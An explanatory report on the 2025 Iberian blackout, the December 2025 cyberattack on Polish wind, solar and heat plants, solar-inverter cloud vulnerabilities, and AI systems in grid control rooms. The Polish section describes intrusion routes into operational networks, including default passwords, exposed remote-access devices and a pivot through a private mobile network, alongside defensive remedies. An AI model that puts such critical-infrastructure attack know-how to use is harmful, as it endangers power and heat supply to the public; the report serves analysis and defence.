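| 12:33:16 | Solar plants at two substations near Badajoz disconnect | 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants disconnect in five provinces | 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe, and the frequency drops | |
| 12:33:21 | The last alternating-current lines to France disconnect | |
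| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France stops | |
| 12:33:29 | The blackout is complete | All remaining supply |

The first four rows add up to 2,535 MW, about a tenth of Spain's demand at the time. The true figure may be higher, because Gouverneur (2025), in *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025*, noted that the change in frequency implied a loss of more than 1,100 MW in the fourth step. No generators in Portugal had disconnected by 12:33:18.

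Automatic load shedding worked as designed in both countries, but it responds to low frequency, not high voltage, so it could not stop this cascade. It may have made the overvoltage worse, because disconnecting customers reduces the current on the lines, which tends to raise the voltage.

The mainland grids of Spain and Portugal lost all the demand they were supplying, 25,638 MW in Spain and 5,900 MW in Portugal, according to the trade publication Digital Substation. More than 50 million people lost power.

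In Ohio in 2003, operators had about an hour between the first line failure and the cascade. In Spain in 2025, they had 57 seconds between the start of the final rise in voltage and the first large disconnection, and another 22 seconds before the Spanish and Portuguese grids began to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe. An operator needs longer than that to decide to connect a reactor, check the decision and carry it out.

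### The overvoltage feedback loop

The voltage kept rising because each disconnection helped to cause the next one:

1. The voltage at a power plant exceeds the limit set in its protection, and the plant disconnects.
2. The plant had been absorbing reactive power. Without it, more reactive power stays in the grid and raises the voltage.
3. The plant's real power is gone too. Lines that carried it now have less current, so they absorb less reactive power, and the voltage rises again.
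4. The voltage reaches the limit of another plant.

A common approximation gives the size of each rise:

ΔV ≈ V × ΔQ / S

Here V is the normal voltage and ΔQ is the reactive power that the grid no longer absorbs. S is the short-circuit capacity, which measures how firmly the network holds its voltage at that point. Suppose S is 10,000 megavolt-amperes and the voltage has reached 431 kilovolts. If a plant absorbing 100 units of reactive power disconnects, the voltage rises by 4 kilovolts to 435. If that rise disconnects plants absorbing another 200 units, the voltage rises by 8 more to 443, which is enough to disconnect every plant with a limit of 440 kilovolts.

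The chain stops only if the voltage does not reach the next limit or something absorbs the extra reactive power quickly enough. The panel's simulations showed that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade.

### Fixed ratios, tight limits and unseen solar panels

Spanish rules made wind and solar plants worsen the voltage swings instead of damping them. The plants ran at a fixed power factor, which means that reactive power always stayed in the same proportion to real power:

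Q = k × P

If k is 0.2, a plant that produces 100 MW absorbs 20 units of reactive power. When its output falls to 50 MW, it absorbs only 10, even if the voltage is already too high. At that ratio, the 500 MW reduction at 12:32 would have left 100 more units in the grid. A plant in voltage control mode absorbs more as the voltage rises, whatever its output. EPRI (2025) noted that Spain had for years required new renewable plants to have this capability but had not used it. The grid operator planned to start using it in late 2025.

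Conventional power stations were supposed to control the voltage, but several large ones reached their required reactive output less than 75% of the time. The rules did not specify how quickly stations had to respond, and those that fell short paid no penalty.

Spain's highest permitted voltage was also at most 5 kilovolts below the level at which generators could disconnect. Spain allowed its 400-kilovolt grid to reach 435 kilovolts, but required generators to stay connected only up to 435 or 440, depending on their age. Elsewhere in Europe, the 400-kilovolt grid normally stays between 380 and 420. A stricter limit alone might not have helped at 12:32, when the voltage was below 420, but it could have forced the operator to keep more reserves ready.

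Many plants did not meet the existing requirements, and Digital Substation counts at least ten disconnections that broke the rules. Some plants' limits were too low, and others disconnected without the short delay that would have let a brief rise pass.

Whether a relay disconnects equipment also depends on where it measures the voltage. The first transformer near Granada disconnected when the voltage on the 400-kilovolt main grid was 417.9 kilovolts, within the normal European range. Its protection had responded to high voltage on the 220-kilovolt side, according to Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout*. An operator who saw only the 400-kilovolt reading would have had no reason to expect the disconnection.

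The operators had even less information about small solar units, because most units below 1 MW, including those on roofs, sent no live measurements to the transmission operator or local network companies. Data from inverter manufacturers showed that many of these units disconnected as the voltage rose. In a control room, this appears as an increase in demand, because a house whose solar units have switched off draws its power from the grid. The panel estimated that net demand on local grids rose by about 317 MW just before the collapse. It attributed part of the rise to rooftop solar but could not determine how much.

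### Restoring power

Portugal's transmission grid was fully back at 00:22 the next morning, almost 12 hours after the blackout began. Spain's was fully back at about 04:00, after 15 and a half hours.

Spain restarted partly with power from France and Morocco and partly with stations that can start without an outside supply. Local attempts to restart failed in six areas, including Galicia and Andalusia, so engineers had to bring in power from neighbouring areas. Portugal restarted from two of its own power stations and had reconnected to the rest of Europe by 18:36.

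Some phone systems at power plants and local network companies stopped working, and small solar units that nobody could control made the first restored areas unstable. The panel recommended realistic tests of restart equipment every three years and at least 24 hours of backup power for communications. Spain's competition and markets regulator, CNMC, later warned that nobody had ever fully tested the restoration process, according to *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures* (González, 2026).

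### Were renewables to blame?

Euronews (2026) reported that the blackout raised doubts about Spain's dependence on renewable energy and its plan to close its nuclear plants. The panel found no single cause. The American laboratory NREL pointed out that the share of renewables that day was similar to the share on previous days, when the grid had not failed.

Damian Cortinas, who chairs ENTSO-E's board, said in October 2025 that Spain's growing reliance on renewables played no role in the blackout. That claim looks too broad given the final report's findings. All three large disconnections involved wind and solar plants, the plants' fixed power factor amplified the voltage swings, and converters caused the first oscillation.

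Solar power was also indirectly linked to the blackout, because it displaces conventional stations when the sun shines, and under Spanish rules only those stations adjusted to the voltage. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) found that fewer conventional units were scheduled on 28 April than on any earlier day of 2025.

This evidence counts against Spain's way of connecting solar and wind plants more than against the technology. The same plants could have helped hold the voltage down if the rules had required it.

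### Would more inertia have helped?

The panel simulated the event with much higher inertia and found that Spain and Portugal would still have fallen out of step with Europe, according to a passage from its report quoted in UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout*. Low inertia in Spain was another common explanation for the blackout, but NREL reported an inertia of 2.3 seconds, above the European minimum of 2. Inertia slows changes in frequency but absorbs no reactive power, and the cascade was already under way when the frequency began to fall.

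Conventional generators can control voltage as well as supply inertia, so having more of them might still have stopped the cascade if they had responded as required.

### How responsible was the grid operator?

The panel had no mandate to assign blame, and each side can cite some of its evidence against the other. The transmission operator, Red Eléctrica, was responsible for keeping enough voltage control available. A generator in Andalusia had become unavailable the evening before. Red Eléctrica found a replacement for the night but decided, after a security assessment, that it didn't need one during the day.

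EPRI added that operators had taken more than 100 manual switching actions affecting the voltage that morning. It warned that such rapid switching can outpace contingency analysis, which runs only every few minutes. EPRI asked why the operators had not started hydroelectric plants to damp the oscillations.

These are reasonable criticisms, but two of Spain's largest generating companies, Iberdrola and Endesa, paid for the review and supplied much of its data. Generators were responsible for their own reactive output and protection settings, and the panel found fault with both. The panel also had serious trouble getting good data from several Spanish generating and network companies, so what happened on their side is less certain.

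Spain's regulator, the CNMC, is now deciding on penalties. It expects to close about fifty cases in March 2027 and has left Red Eléctrica's until last, according to Qué!'s *Las multas de la CNMC por el gran apagón eléctrico* (2026). El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026) reported that only three cases involve alleged very serious violations, by Redeia (Red Eléctrica's parent company), Iberdrola and one other company. The first proposed fines are for minor violations, which carry a maximum of €600,000, according to Qué!'s *La CNMC prepara las primeras multas por el apagón* (2026).

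Economía Digital's *La CNMC castiga a Red Eléctrica por disparar el uso de gas* (2026) reported that CNMC has also cut Red Eléctrica's performance payment for 2025 by 84%. CNMC made the cut because of forecasting errors and a sharp increase in the use of gas plants to stabilise the grid, so it is not a ruling on who caused the blackout.

The regulator, CNMC, confirmed that the voltage could occasionally reach 435 kilovolts, and the panel urged regulators to monitor whether their rules work. On the evidence so far, the operator kept too little voltage control available, generators failed to provide some of the control required of them, and the rules did not prevent either failure.

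### Many devices and one signal

Virginia's data centres and Spain's power plants failed in a similar way. Many separate devices with similar settings measured the same disturbance and disconnected at nearly the same time. By the operators' calculations, the Spanish grid met the N-1 rule that morning, meaning it could withstand the loss of any single listed element. But a shared setting can make hundreds of devices disconnect together, which has the same effect as losing one very large element that planners have not listed.

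Suppose an area has 100 data centres of 15 MW each, and a typical fault has a 10% chance of disconnecting any one of them. The average loss is 150 MW per fault. If the sites respond independently, fewer than one fault in a thousand disconnects more than 300 MW. If they all have the same settings and are exposed to the same voltage dip, the average is still 150 MW, but one fault in ten disconnects all 1,500 MW. Records of how often single sites disconnect would look the same in both cases.

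Shalin Savalia, an electrical engineer at Amazon Web Services, argues in POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* that data centre companies created this problem by copying designs from site to site. He wants the companies to stop using the counting logic, and he wants utilities to publish how their lines reconnect. The new rules would affect his employer, but he concedes that riding through faults will be costly and that some existing sites can't do it.

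PJM sees a precedent in wind and solar plants, whose inverters were once set to disconnect during minor disturbances. It adopted voluntary guidelines for them in 2019, and Savalia notes that mandatory standards eventually followed.

Varying the settings would probably have helped in Virginia, where fewer sites would have disconnected at the third dip. It would have done less in Spain, where plants already had different limits and disconnected at different moments, but each disconnection raised the voltage towards the next plant's limit. Spain needed equipment that counteracted the voltage rise, so the panel recommended voltage control mode for generators and automatic switching for reactors. Such equipment needs careful tuning, since converters had also caused the first oscillation.

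Albustami and Taha (2025), in *The Iberian Blackout*, propose calculating in advance whether the next disconnection, change in output or switching action could push the voltage past the relays' limits before the voltage controls respond. The calculation depends on knowing the limits actually set in each relay and where that relay measures the voltage. Spain's operators lacked reliable information of this kind for many plants, and NERC did not ask American utilities to collect it from data centres until May 2026.

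## The December 2025 attack on Poland's wind, solar and heat plants

On 29 December 2025, during frost and snowstorms, intruders disabled control equipment at about 30 wind and solar farms in Poland. The same day they attacked a manufacturing company and two combined heat and power plants, which generate electricity and supply heat to homes. No customer lost electricity or heat. Dragos' *Poland Power Grid Attack Targets Distributed Energy Facilities* describes this as the first major coordinated attack on distributed energy resources (DER), the small generators and batteries connected to local networks.

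Poland's national computer emergency response team, CERT Polska, led the investigation. The table draws on its *Energy Sector Incident Report*, published in January 2026, and its *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, which in August 2026 disclosed the attack on the smaller heat plant.

| Target | What the intruders did | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| About 30 wind and solar farms | Disabled controllers and communication devices | Network companies lost remote view and control, but the farms kept generating |
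| Heat and power plant with almost half a million heat customers | Stole data, then tried to erase the plant's computers | Security software stopped the erasure on more than 100 machines, and the heat stayed on |
| Heat and power plant supplying 50,000 residents | Stopped industrial controllers and locked them with a password | A steam turbine and a water treatment system shut down for a short time |
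| Manufacturing company | Ran a program to destroy files | No effect on the energy supply |

### Farms that ran without remote control

Each farm feeds its power into the local grid through a substation that usually has no staff on site. A remote terminal unit there connects the farm to the distribution company's SCADA system. The intruders loaded corrupted software onto some of these units and deleted the files on others, so the units could not start. They also reset communication devices and changed their passwords, apparently to slow repairs.

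The distribution companies could then neither monitor the farms nor control them. SecurityWeek explained that the farms kept generating because most industrial devices stay in their last known state when communications fail. A wind turbine has its own controller and doesn't need constant instructions from a distant control room.

This kind of failure is preferable on a cold day when the grid needs power. It would be a disadvantage if a line were overloaded or the voltage too high, because operators could not order the farms to reduce their output and would have to phone the owners or send crews. In two cases the intruders also disabled protective relays, as the attackers near Kyiv had tried to do in 2016.

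Marcin Dudek, the head of CERT Polska, said in The Kyiv Independent's *Russia forged new cyber weapons to attack Ukraine. Now they're going international* that staff at first took the lost connections for a device fault because the plants were still producing power. The warning came from an operator who monitored all the plants. A single lost connection is routine, but if each of 30 sites loses its connection on one day in 100, the chance that all 30 independently lose theirs on a given day is 1 in 10⁶⁰. Somebody who sees all 30 can therefore rule out coincidence. The article also describes solar plants dropping off the grid, which conflicts with Dudek's account and CERT Polska's findings.

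### The large heat plant and the manufacturer

Intruders were in the large heat plant's network as early as March 2025. They copied passwords and were particularly interested in computers with "scada" in their names. CERT Polska could not confirm that the same people were behind the activity in the spring and late in the year.

On 29 December the intruders launched a wiper, a program that destroys data, across the plant's network. The antivirus software did not detect it, but a second security program had placed decoy files on the computers and blocked the wiper when it started to change them. This defence works against unfamiliar malware because legitimate programs should not touch the decoys. The intruders tried again that day with a slightly modified wiper and failed again. They also attacked the disks of the plant's servers directly.

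The intruders used a different wiper at the manufacturing company. CERT Polska concluded that a large language model had probably written the part that overwrote files, because its style differed from the rest and it contained nonsensical comments. AI may have saved the intruders some work, but it did not make the wiper better. Although the overwriting code skipped sections of each file, apparently to save time, it ran more slowly than a program that overwrote everything.

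### From a wind farm to a turbine

The smaller heat plant lost its steam turbine at about 7 a.m. Contractors were doing maintenance there, so the plant assumed that they had made a mistake and reported the event only for information. CERT Polska knew about the other attacks and treated it as a possible cyberattack. The investigation took more than three months, partly because the intruders had damaged the device they came through. The analysts had to work backwards from the stopped turbine:

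1. The intruders entered a wind farm's network through a device that provided remote access from the internet.
2. They reached the farm's cellular router, which was connected to a private mobile network managed by the distribution company.
3. On that network they found a controller at the heat plant that still had its default password.
4. The controller was also connected to the plant's OT network, and through it they reached the equipment that ran the turbine.

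The distribution company required farms to exchange data with its control centre over a simple serial connection, which makes it harder for an intruder at a farm to break into the company's own network. The wind farm complied, but no requirement covered the router's administration page, which was accessible from the farm's ordinary network, so the intruders could bypass the serial connection. The heat plant's firewall withstood repeated login attempts, but the intruders were already inside the network it protected.

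The intruders explored the plant for a week before they stopped its controllers. Staff began repairs at about 7:30, almost three hours before the intruders left. The staff reset the controllers and reloaded the control programs from backups. This kept the outage short but erased the controllers' logs, so investigators lost evidence.

The private mobile network allowed any device to contact any other. With n devices, that adds this many possible connections to the n that the control centre needs:

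n × (n − 1) / 2

The control centre needs 300 connections to reach 300 devices, but the open network also allows 44,850 connections between the devices themselves, so one weak device is enough to endanger the others. If each device independently has a 1% chance of having a usable weakness, the probability that at least one does is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%.

CERT Polska knew of no earlier real attack that had entered an OT network through a private mobile network. It found in surveys that the same open configuration was common in Poland, and believes it is widespread abroad too.

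### Weaknesses and remedies

The intruders needed few advanced techniques at the wind and solar farms. Every farm had a remote access device that was exposed to the internet and required only a password to log in. Some of these devices had known flaws that had gone unpatched for long periods. Companies in the industry also commonly reuse accounts and passwords across sites, so one stolen password may give access to many of them. CERT Polska could not determine exactly how the intruders got in because they had erased the devices' logs.

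Inside the farms, many controllers and communication devices still had their default passwords. Display computers survived where the password differed from the one the intruders knew, because the intruders' guesses failed.

Hitachi Energy, which made many of the damaged controllers, pointed to outdated software, default passwords and security features that customers had not switched on, according to The Hacker News. That explanation is accurate but incomplete. Some controllers could check that new software came from the manufacturer, but the check was off by default and no customer had turned it on. Even if it had been on, it might have failed because of a flaw that Hitachi fixed only in a later version.

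Small sites are also harder to protect because, as Dragos noted, they have tight budgets, need remote access for maintenance and often fall below the size at which security rules apply. Owners save money by installing the same equipment with the same settings everywhere. In Zero Day's *Attack Against Poland's Grid Disrupted Communication Devices at About 30 Sites*, Dragos warned that one flaw in a widely used firewall then becomes "a system-wide compromise". This is the same common-cause failure as in Virginia's data centres, except that in Poland attackers exploited it.

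CERT Polska recommended that companies with private mobile networks:

- stop devices on the network from contacting one another unless they need to;
- trust the network no more than the internet if they cannot check its configuration;
- allow only listed connections between the network and OT, and watch for unusual traffic;
- change default passwords and close administration pages to the network;
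- keep logs in a central place and include the network in security tests.

The first measure would have blocked the route from the wind farm to the heat plant. A new password on the heat plant's controller might also have blocked it, but would have protected only that plant. CERT Polska also urged companies to report unexplained failures, because the smaller plant's report "for information" had led to the discovery.

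### Military intelligence or the FSB?

Investigators agree that the attackers were probably Russian but disagree about which service they worked for. ESET (2026) attributed the attack with medium confidence to Sandworm, a group linked to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. Dragos reached a similar conclusion with moderate confidence. CERT Polska instead found links to a group known as Static Tundra or Berserk Bear, which security researchers connect to Centre 16 of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service.

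ESET based its attribution mainly on the malware and the attackers' methods. The wiper resembled ZOV, which attackers had used against Ukrainian companies. ESET attributes ZOV to Sandworm with high confidence, and it knew of no other group that had used wipers against targets in the European Union. CERT Polska compared the wiper with older Sandworm tools and found only general similarities, too few for an attribution. The program at the manufacturer did not help identify the attackers, because code written by a language model carries little trace of the person who requested it.

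CERT Polska links the attack to Static Tundra because the intruders worked through hijacked servers and routers that largely matched equipment Cisco and the FBI had already linked to the group. The weak point in this attribution is that nobody had publicly tied Static Tundra to a destructive attack before.

Both could be partly right. According to The Hacker News, ESET acknowledged that another group might have prepared the attack and worked with Sandworm. But the intruders used the matching equipment to deploy the wiper as well as to prepare the attack, which makes a simple handover from one group to the other less likely. The equipment is therefore better evidence than the resemblance between programs, though Russian services might share either.

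In July 2026 Britain and EU member states blamed Centre 16 for the attack, according to the UK government's *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions*. The European Union's *Cyber / Russia* statement also blames the unit for sabotaging Polish heat and power plants. Neither statement gives evidence, so outsiders can't tell whether the governments had independent intelligence or relied on CERT Polska's analysis. Russia denies such operations, according to The Record's *Russia's FSB blamed for Poland grid attack*. At the end of July, MITRE's *2025 Poland Wiper Attacks* (2026), an entry in a widely used catalogue of cyberattacks, still listed both attributions.

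### If every site had stopped at once

The Polish government first said the country had come "very close to a blackout", according to Notes from Poland. But Prime Minister Donald Tusk then said the attacks could not have caused one, according to Polskie Radio's *“There was no threat of a blackout,” PM Tusk says* (2026).

The affected sites had a capacity of about 1.2 GW, roughly 5% of Poland's output, according to ThaiCERT's *Coordinated Cyberattacks Hit Polish Power Plants, Impacting Over 30 Sites*. The same capacity would have been 4% of the record 30 GW output on 14 January reported in the Polish government's *Poland Stops Cyberattacks on Energy Infrastructure* (2026). The real loss would probably have been smaller, because solar farms produce little in a Polish December.

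Poland shares its frequency with most of continental Europe, whose operators keep reserves for a sudden loss of 3 GW. Suppose that the running generators have a capacity of 300 GW and an inertia constant of 4 seconds. By the formula for the rate of change of frequency, losing 1.2 GW would initially lower the frequency by:

50 × 1.2 / (2 × 4 × 300) = 0.025 Hz per second

Reserves begin to respond within seconds, so a loss of this size should not by itself cause a collapse. The grid operator, PSE, saw no effect on stability, and CERT Polska reported that analyses indicated the grid would have remained stable even if all 30 farms had stopped. CERT Polska limited this conclusion to the conditions at the time and did not publish the calculations.

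Dragos was more worried. It expected local outages rather than a national blackout, but also warned that suddenly losing so much generation could disturb the frequency enough to start a cascade. Zero Day compared this with the Iberian blackout. The comparison is weak because Spain lost about twice as much generation and its cascade began with high voltage, not low frequency. Voltage depends on local conditions, so an attack on 30 farms in one area would have been more dangerous than one on 30 farms spread across Poland.

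Future grids may be less able to withstand a similar attack. A Dragos specialist told Cyber Daily that countries with 50% or more renewable power should take particular note of the attack, because they have fewer thermal power stations to fall back on. Poland gets about a quarter of its electricity from renewables.

It is also uncertain how close the intruders came to stopping the farms. CERT Polska thought the intruders had enough access to disrupt generation. Dragos said full control would also have required detailed knowledge of each site, according to The Record's *Cyberattack on Poland's power grid hit around 30 facilities, new report says*. The logs were too poor to show whether the intruders had tried to send operating commands. Dragos thought in January that the attack looked rushed and opportunistic. That description doesn't fit the smaller heat plant, where CERT Polska later found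 that the intruders had explored for a week and stopped a turbine.

The British government said that 500,000 people could have lost electricity. That is close to the number of people the large plant supplies with heat, so officials may have confused heat with electricity. Losing heat could have been worse, because the European grid can replace a power station's electricity within seconds, while a city's heating network usually isn't connected to another network that could supply it.

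### Solar inverters and their cloud platforms

The intruders in Poland had to damage equipment at each farm separately. Attackers could reach many small solar units more easily through their inverters, which convert the panels' direct current into the grid's alternating current. Many inverters connect to a cloud platform run by the manufacturer, where owners check their output and installers can change settings or update software.

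In March 2025 the security company Forescout published *SUN:DOWN*, a study disclosing 46 vulnerabilities in inverters, their communication devices and cloud platforms from three large manufacturers, Sungrow, Growatt and SMA. Some could have let an outsider take over users' accounts or devices and change how much power the inverters delivered. The manufacturers fixed the flaws after Forescout reported them.

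Forescout cited an estimate that an attacker would need to control about 4.5 GW, less than 2% of Europe's solar capacity, to push Europe's grid frequency down to 49 Hz, where automatic load shedding begins. At 5 kW per home, that would take 900,000 homes. These are far too many to break into one at a time, but a single flaw in a cloud platform could expose them together. The estimate applies best to a sunny afternoon, because an attacker can cut only the power that inverters are producing at the time.

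The count of 46 flaws is a poor measure of the risk, since one serious flaw can be enough for an attack and most of the others may be of no use to an attacker. The study found the flaws but did not show that anyone had used them against a grid. An intruder could also falsify the measurements that inverters report, which would mislead any program that uses them to judge whether a command is safe.

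Separating the devices from one another, the main remedy for the private mobile network in Poland, would not solve this problem, because the manufacturer's platform is supposed to reach every inverter. The damage would be smaller if each inverter limited how far and how fast a remote command could change its output. This limit would have to be one that the platform's software updates could not change, or an intruder who controlled the platform could remove it first.

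## What AI systems do in grid control rooms today

The relays that disconnected Spanish power plants and the malware that opened breakers near Kyiv followed fixed instructions. Grid companies are now adding artificial intelligence (AI), here meaning programs that learn from data and can respond to cases nobody wrote a rule for. Most of these programs read measurements and advise people. A few can send commands, and Switzerland's transmission operator, Swissgrid, has let one do so without human approval since 2025.

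| System | Status | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| aLLarMa, from EPRI | Public test version | Answers questions about alarms and suggests basic actions |
| AI Genie, at the California ISO | In service | Checks planned outages and flags problems for reviewers |
| Qihang, at State Grid Jiaxing | In service | Finds information, makes calls and prepares work tickets for dispatchers |
| SEA-IT, from the US laboratory NLR | Research tool | Proposes steps that an operator accepts or rejects |
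| Self-healing system in Shenzhen | Trial on a simulated fault, 2025 | Locates a fault and switches to a backup supply |
| Dispatch agent in Xinchang County | Pilot, 2026 | Sends commands to hydroelectric units and lines |
| Optimizer Autopilot, at Swissgrid | In service since 2025 | Activates balancing energy without approval |

### Assistants that read and advise

The California Independent System Operator (CAISO) coordinates reliability for much of the western United States. Companies that want to take a generator or line out of service send it more than 700 new requests a day, and reviewing them takes about 40 hours of staff time. These figures come from Khuhro, in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, an account of a 2026 conference panel. Khuhro is an executive at OATI, which worked with CAISO to build its AI system.

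The system consists of several AI agents. Each night, one checks more than 500 outage requests for the next day in under eight minutes and writes a report for the reviewers, who make the final decisions. Another answers questions about operating procedures and cites the passages it used. A third monitors critical outages as conditions change. Khaled Abdul-Rahman, CAISO's technology chief, said during the pilot that freeing up operators' time could make a real difference, according to Enlit World.

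Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot* reports that CAISO's operators were still testing each agent separately in July 2025 because AI systems can "hallucinate", or produce plausible but false statements. Khuhro reports how fast the finished system works but not how many dangerous outages it misses. Missed outages matter because a wrong outage list can mislead everyone who relies on it, as MISO's did in 2003.

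Other assistants help with alarms. *Generative AI for Grid Operations* (Kroposki, 2025) reports that a control room can receive 1,000 in an hour. EPRI's aLLarMa lets an operator ask in plain English which alarms matter, and answers with a diagram, a table and an explanation. EPRI's *View from the TOP Webinar Series 2026* (2026) explains that the grid data stay separate from the language model and claims that this eliminates hallucinations. The separation can keep invented alarms out of the table, but the model still writes the explanation, which can be wrong. A 2026 update added "basic suggested actions" to aLLarMa.

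The National Laboratory of the Rockies (NLR), formerly NREL, is developing an alarm tool called SEA-IT. In Kroposki's example, the tool detects that lines are overloading and shows the operator a yes-or-no prompt to rerun a calculation. It then detects that the frequency is falling and shows a similar-looking prompt to adjust the power stations. Answering "yes" to the second prompt changes the output of generators, whereas the first only updates a calculation.

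In China, State Grid Jiaxing uses an assistant called Qihang on its local network. On 30 July 2025, about four hours after a typhoon reached the coast, a dispatcher used it to deal with a disconnected line. China Daily (2025) reported that a pilot with Qihang cut the time dispatchers spent looking for information by 30%. The company also claimed that "efficiency" for critical operations rose by more than 40%, which is hard to interpret without knowing what it measured.

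### Systems that send commands

When generation and consumption in Switzerland deviate from their schedules, Swissgrid activates control energy, meaning suppliers raise or lower their output at short notice for a price. Swissgrid's Optimizer at first only recommended which offers to accept. According to Steiner in *Artificial intelligence in grid operations*, operators hardly used it, partly because it took too much time, and Swissgrid brought in interns to help them.

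Between January and May 2025, Swissgrid switched the Optimizer to automatic operation. The program forecasts the imbalance, picks the cheapest suitable offers and activates them. Operators regularly check the results but don't approve each activation.

Swissgrid (2026) reported that its procurement costs fell from 684.5 million francs in 2024 to 462.6 million in 2025, and attributed the drop mainly to better procurement and the autopilot. In its annual report, Swissgrid put the autopilot's savings at tens of millions of francs, so most of the 222 million franc decline probably had other causes.

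The autopilot has limited access. A bad choice could waste money or make an imbalance worse, but nothing in Steiner's description suggests that the program can open a breaker. Software has long adjusted power stations automatically, but using a program that learns from data to decide how much energy to call on, and from whom, is new.

On 12 June 2026, solar output in Xinchang County, in the Chinese province of Zhejiang, rose so much that power began to flow backwards through the local network. An AI agent that State Grid Zhejiang was piloting there ordered hydroelectric units to stop and changed the operation of five lines, which ended the reverse flow, according to Xinhua Silk Road's *State Grid Zhejiang pilots adaptive dispatch system to enhance grid regulation* (2026). The article describes the response as instant and does not mention human approval, so the agent may have acted alone,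 but a dispatcher could also have confirmed the commands.

The company says the area's rate of renewable energy consumption has risen by about 32% in a year. Without a comparison with similar counties, it is unclear how much of the rise the agent caused.

China Southern Power Grid tested a system in Shenzhen that locates a fault, works out how to restore supply and switches to a backup source. It restored power 17 seconds after a simulated fault. China Daily (2025) called this a 95% improvement over manual operation, which implies that manual restoration takes almost six minutes. The test shows that the sequence can work, but one simulated fault is not enough to estimate how often the system would misjudge a real fault and reconnect damaged equipment.

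China is also linking batteries, electric cars and factories into virtual power plants, which software coordinates as if each were a single power station. They could adjust up to 20.4 GW at the end of June 2026, according to Xinhua's *China leverages AI to accelerate power sector's intelligent transformation* (2026). At a charging station in Chengdu, car owners earned 2 or 3 yuan for each kilowatt-hour they fed back to the grid during the summer peaks.

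That capacity does not measure how much AI controls. A State Grid supervisor told Xinhua that AI "will" schedule the cars' charging once they join a virtual power plant. Gao Hongchao, who works on a national research project on virtual power plants, said in Dialogue Earth's *How far can AI improve China's power grid?* that AI use in these plants was at a very early stage and had produced few good results.

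Some other systems are described as more autonomous than the evidence shows. The company that runs a 10 GW hydropower, wind and solar base on the Yalong River launched an AI model in July 2026 that Xinhua says handles forecasting, dispatch and trading. The company's own example is about planning. The model cut the time needed to forecast river flow and draw up a plan from one or two hours to about ten minutes. China Southern Power Grid (2026) demonstrated an agent that writes a plan for a local network in ten minutes, but the plan doesn't operate equipment.

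China Daily's *AI helps boost energy sector's smart shift* (2026) describes a factory manager who typed an order to prioritize production and charge the batteries while power was cheap. The energy system produced a complete schedule within seconds. If the system also carries out the schedule, it is exercising control rather than giving advice, but the newspaper's description of the order doesn't make clear whether it does.

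### Reinforcement learning

The agent in Xinchang uses reinforcement learning, which trains a controller by trial and error, usually in a simulator. At each step the program observes the simulated grid, takes an action and receives a reward, a number that is higher for better results. Over many runs it adjusts its choices to make this sum as large as possible on average:

r₀ + γ × r₁ + γ² × r₂ + …

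Here r₀ is the first reward, r₁ the next, and so on. The factor γ is slightly below 1, so later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one.

In the example of the city with three 400 MW lines and a demand of 750 MW, suppose the program earns one point for every minute in which all customers have power and loses 10,000 points for a blackout. After one line fails, keeping the transfer at 750 MW earns full points until a second line fails. The program can learn to reduce the transfer in time only if a second line sometimes fails in the simulator. Otherwise, it learns that no reduction is necessary.

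The method is attractive for switching because n switches that can each be open or closed have 2ⁿ possible combinations, more than a million for 20 switches. A trained program doesn't have to search them all during an emergency, because most of the computation happens during training.

The French transmission operator RTE made this a popular research problem with Learning to Run a Power Network, a series of competitions that began in 2019. Entrants wrote programs that kept a simulated grid running by rerouting power and adjusting generators. Many strong entries combined machine learning with fixed rules and tested possible actions in a simulator before choosing one.

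In later research, learned controllers have narrower tasks. In *Two-Stage Active Distribution Network Voltage Control via LLM-RL Collaboration* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a language model schedules slower equipment, such as transformers with adjustable voltage ratios. A controller trained by reinforcement learning then adjusts the reactive power of solar inverters in response to measurements.

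### Language models that call power-flow programs

A large language model (LLM) learns from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (Rojas, Albassam and colleagues, 2026) points out that nothing in this training makes the model's answers obey the laws of electricity. An LLM can therefore describe a physically impossible flow of power as fluently as a real one.

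Researchers build LLM agents, which pursue a task by calling other software. The LLM interprets the request and chooses the steps, while a power-flow program calculates the voltage at each point and the load on each line. In tests of electric-car charging, Rojas and colleagues found that an LLM working alone left 7.5 to 9.5 times as much of the cars' energy demand unmet as an agent that called an optimisation program. Diagnosing a grid was harder for their agent, which repaired 17 of 39 simulated cases in which the loss of equipment had pushed the grid beyond its limits.

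Grid-Agent, from the University of Toronto and Concordia University, is designed to bring a simulated grid back within its limits by operating switches, using batteries or disconnecting some demand. In *Grid-Agent*, Zhang, Saber and colleagues (2025) used three standard test grids with 14, 30 and 69 buses, the points where lines, generators and customers connect. Each scenario had up to 29 simultaneous problems, such as overloaded lines.

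Four of the six LLMs solved every scenario, and the other two, both small, solved 63% and 44%. The fastest took less than six seconds on average, and the larger models took more than 16. In Spain, 22 seconds passed between the first large disconnection and the loss of synchronism, so even a successful plan might have come too late.

The perfect scores overstate what the agent could do in a control room, because the tests also let it choose where to place batteries, which an operator can't install in the middle of an emergency. The tests also counted a problem as solved once voltages and loads were back within limits and every bus was connected, even if the repaired grid didn't meet the N-1 rule. One more failure might therefore still have started a cascade.

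GridMind, from Argonne National Laboratory, analyses a grid but does not operate it. Jin, Kim and Kwon (2025) reported in *GridMind* that all six LLMs they tested found the cheapest safe generator output for a 118-bus grid every time. They then asked each LLM to name the five lines whose loss would be most dangerous. Five LLMs named the same lines and gave a maximum overload of 137%. The sixth, GPT-5 Mini, named one different line and gave a maximum of 165%.

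Jin and colleagues suggest that GPT-5 Mini may have found a problem the other five agents missed. A power-flow program returns the same output for the same input, so the agents must have given it different inputs or interpreted its output differently. Either five agents missed the worst overload, or GPT-5 Mini reported an overload that the others' calculations did not contain. The experiment can't show which, because it had no reference answer for this task.

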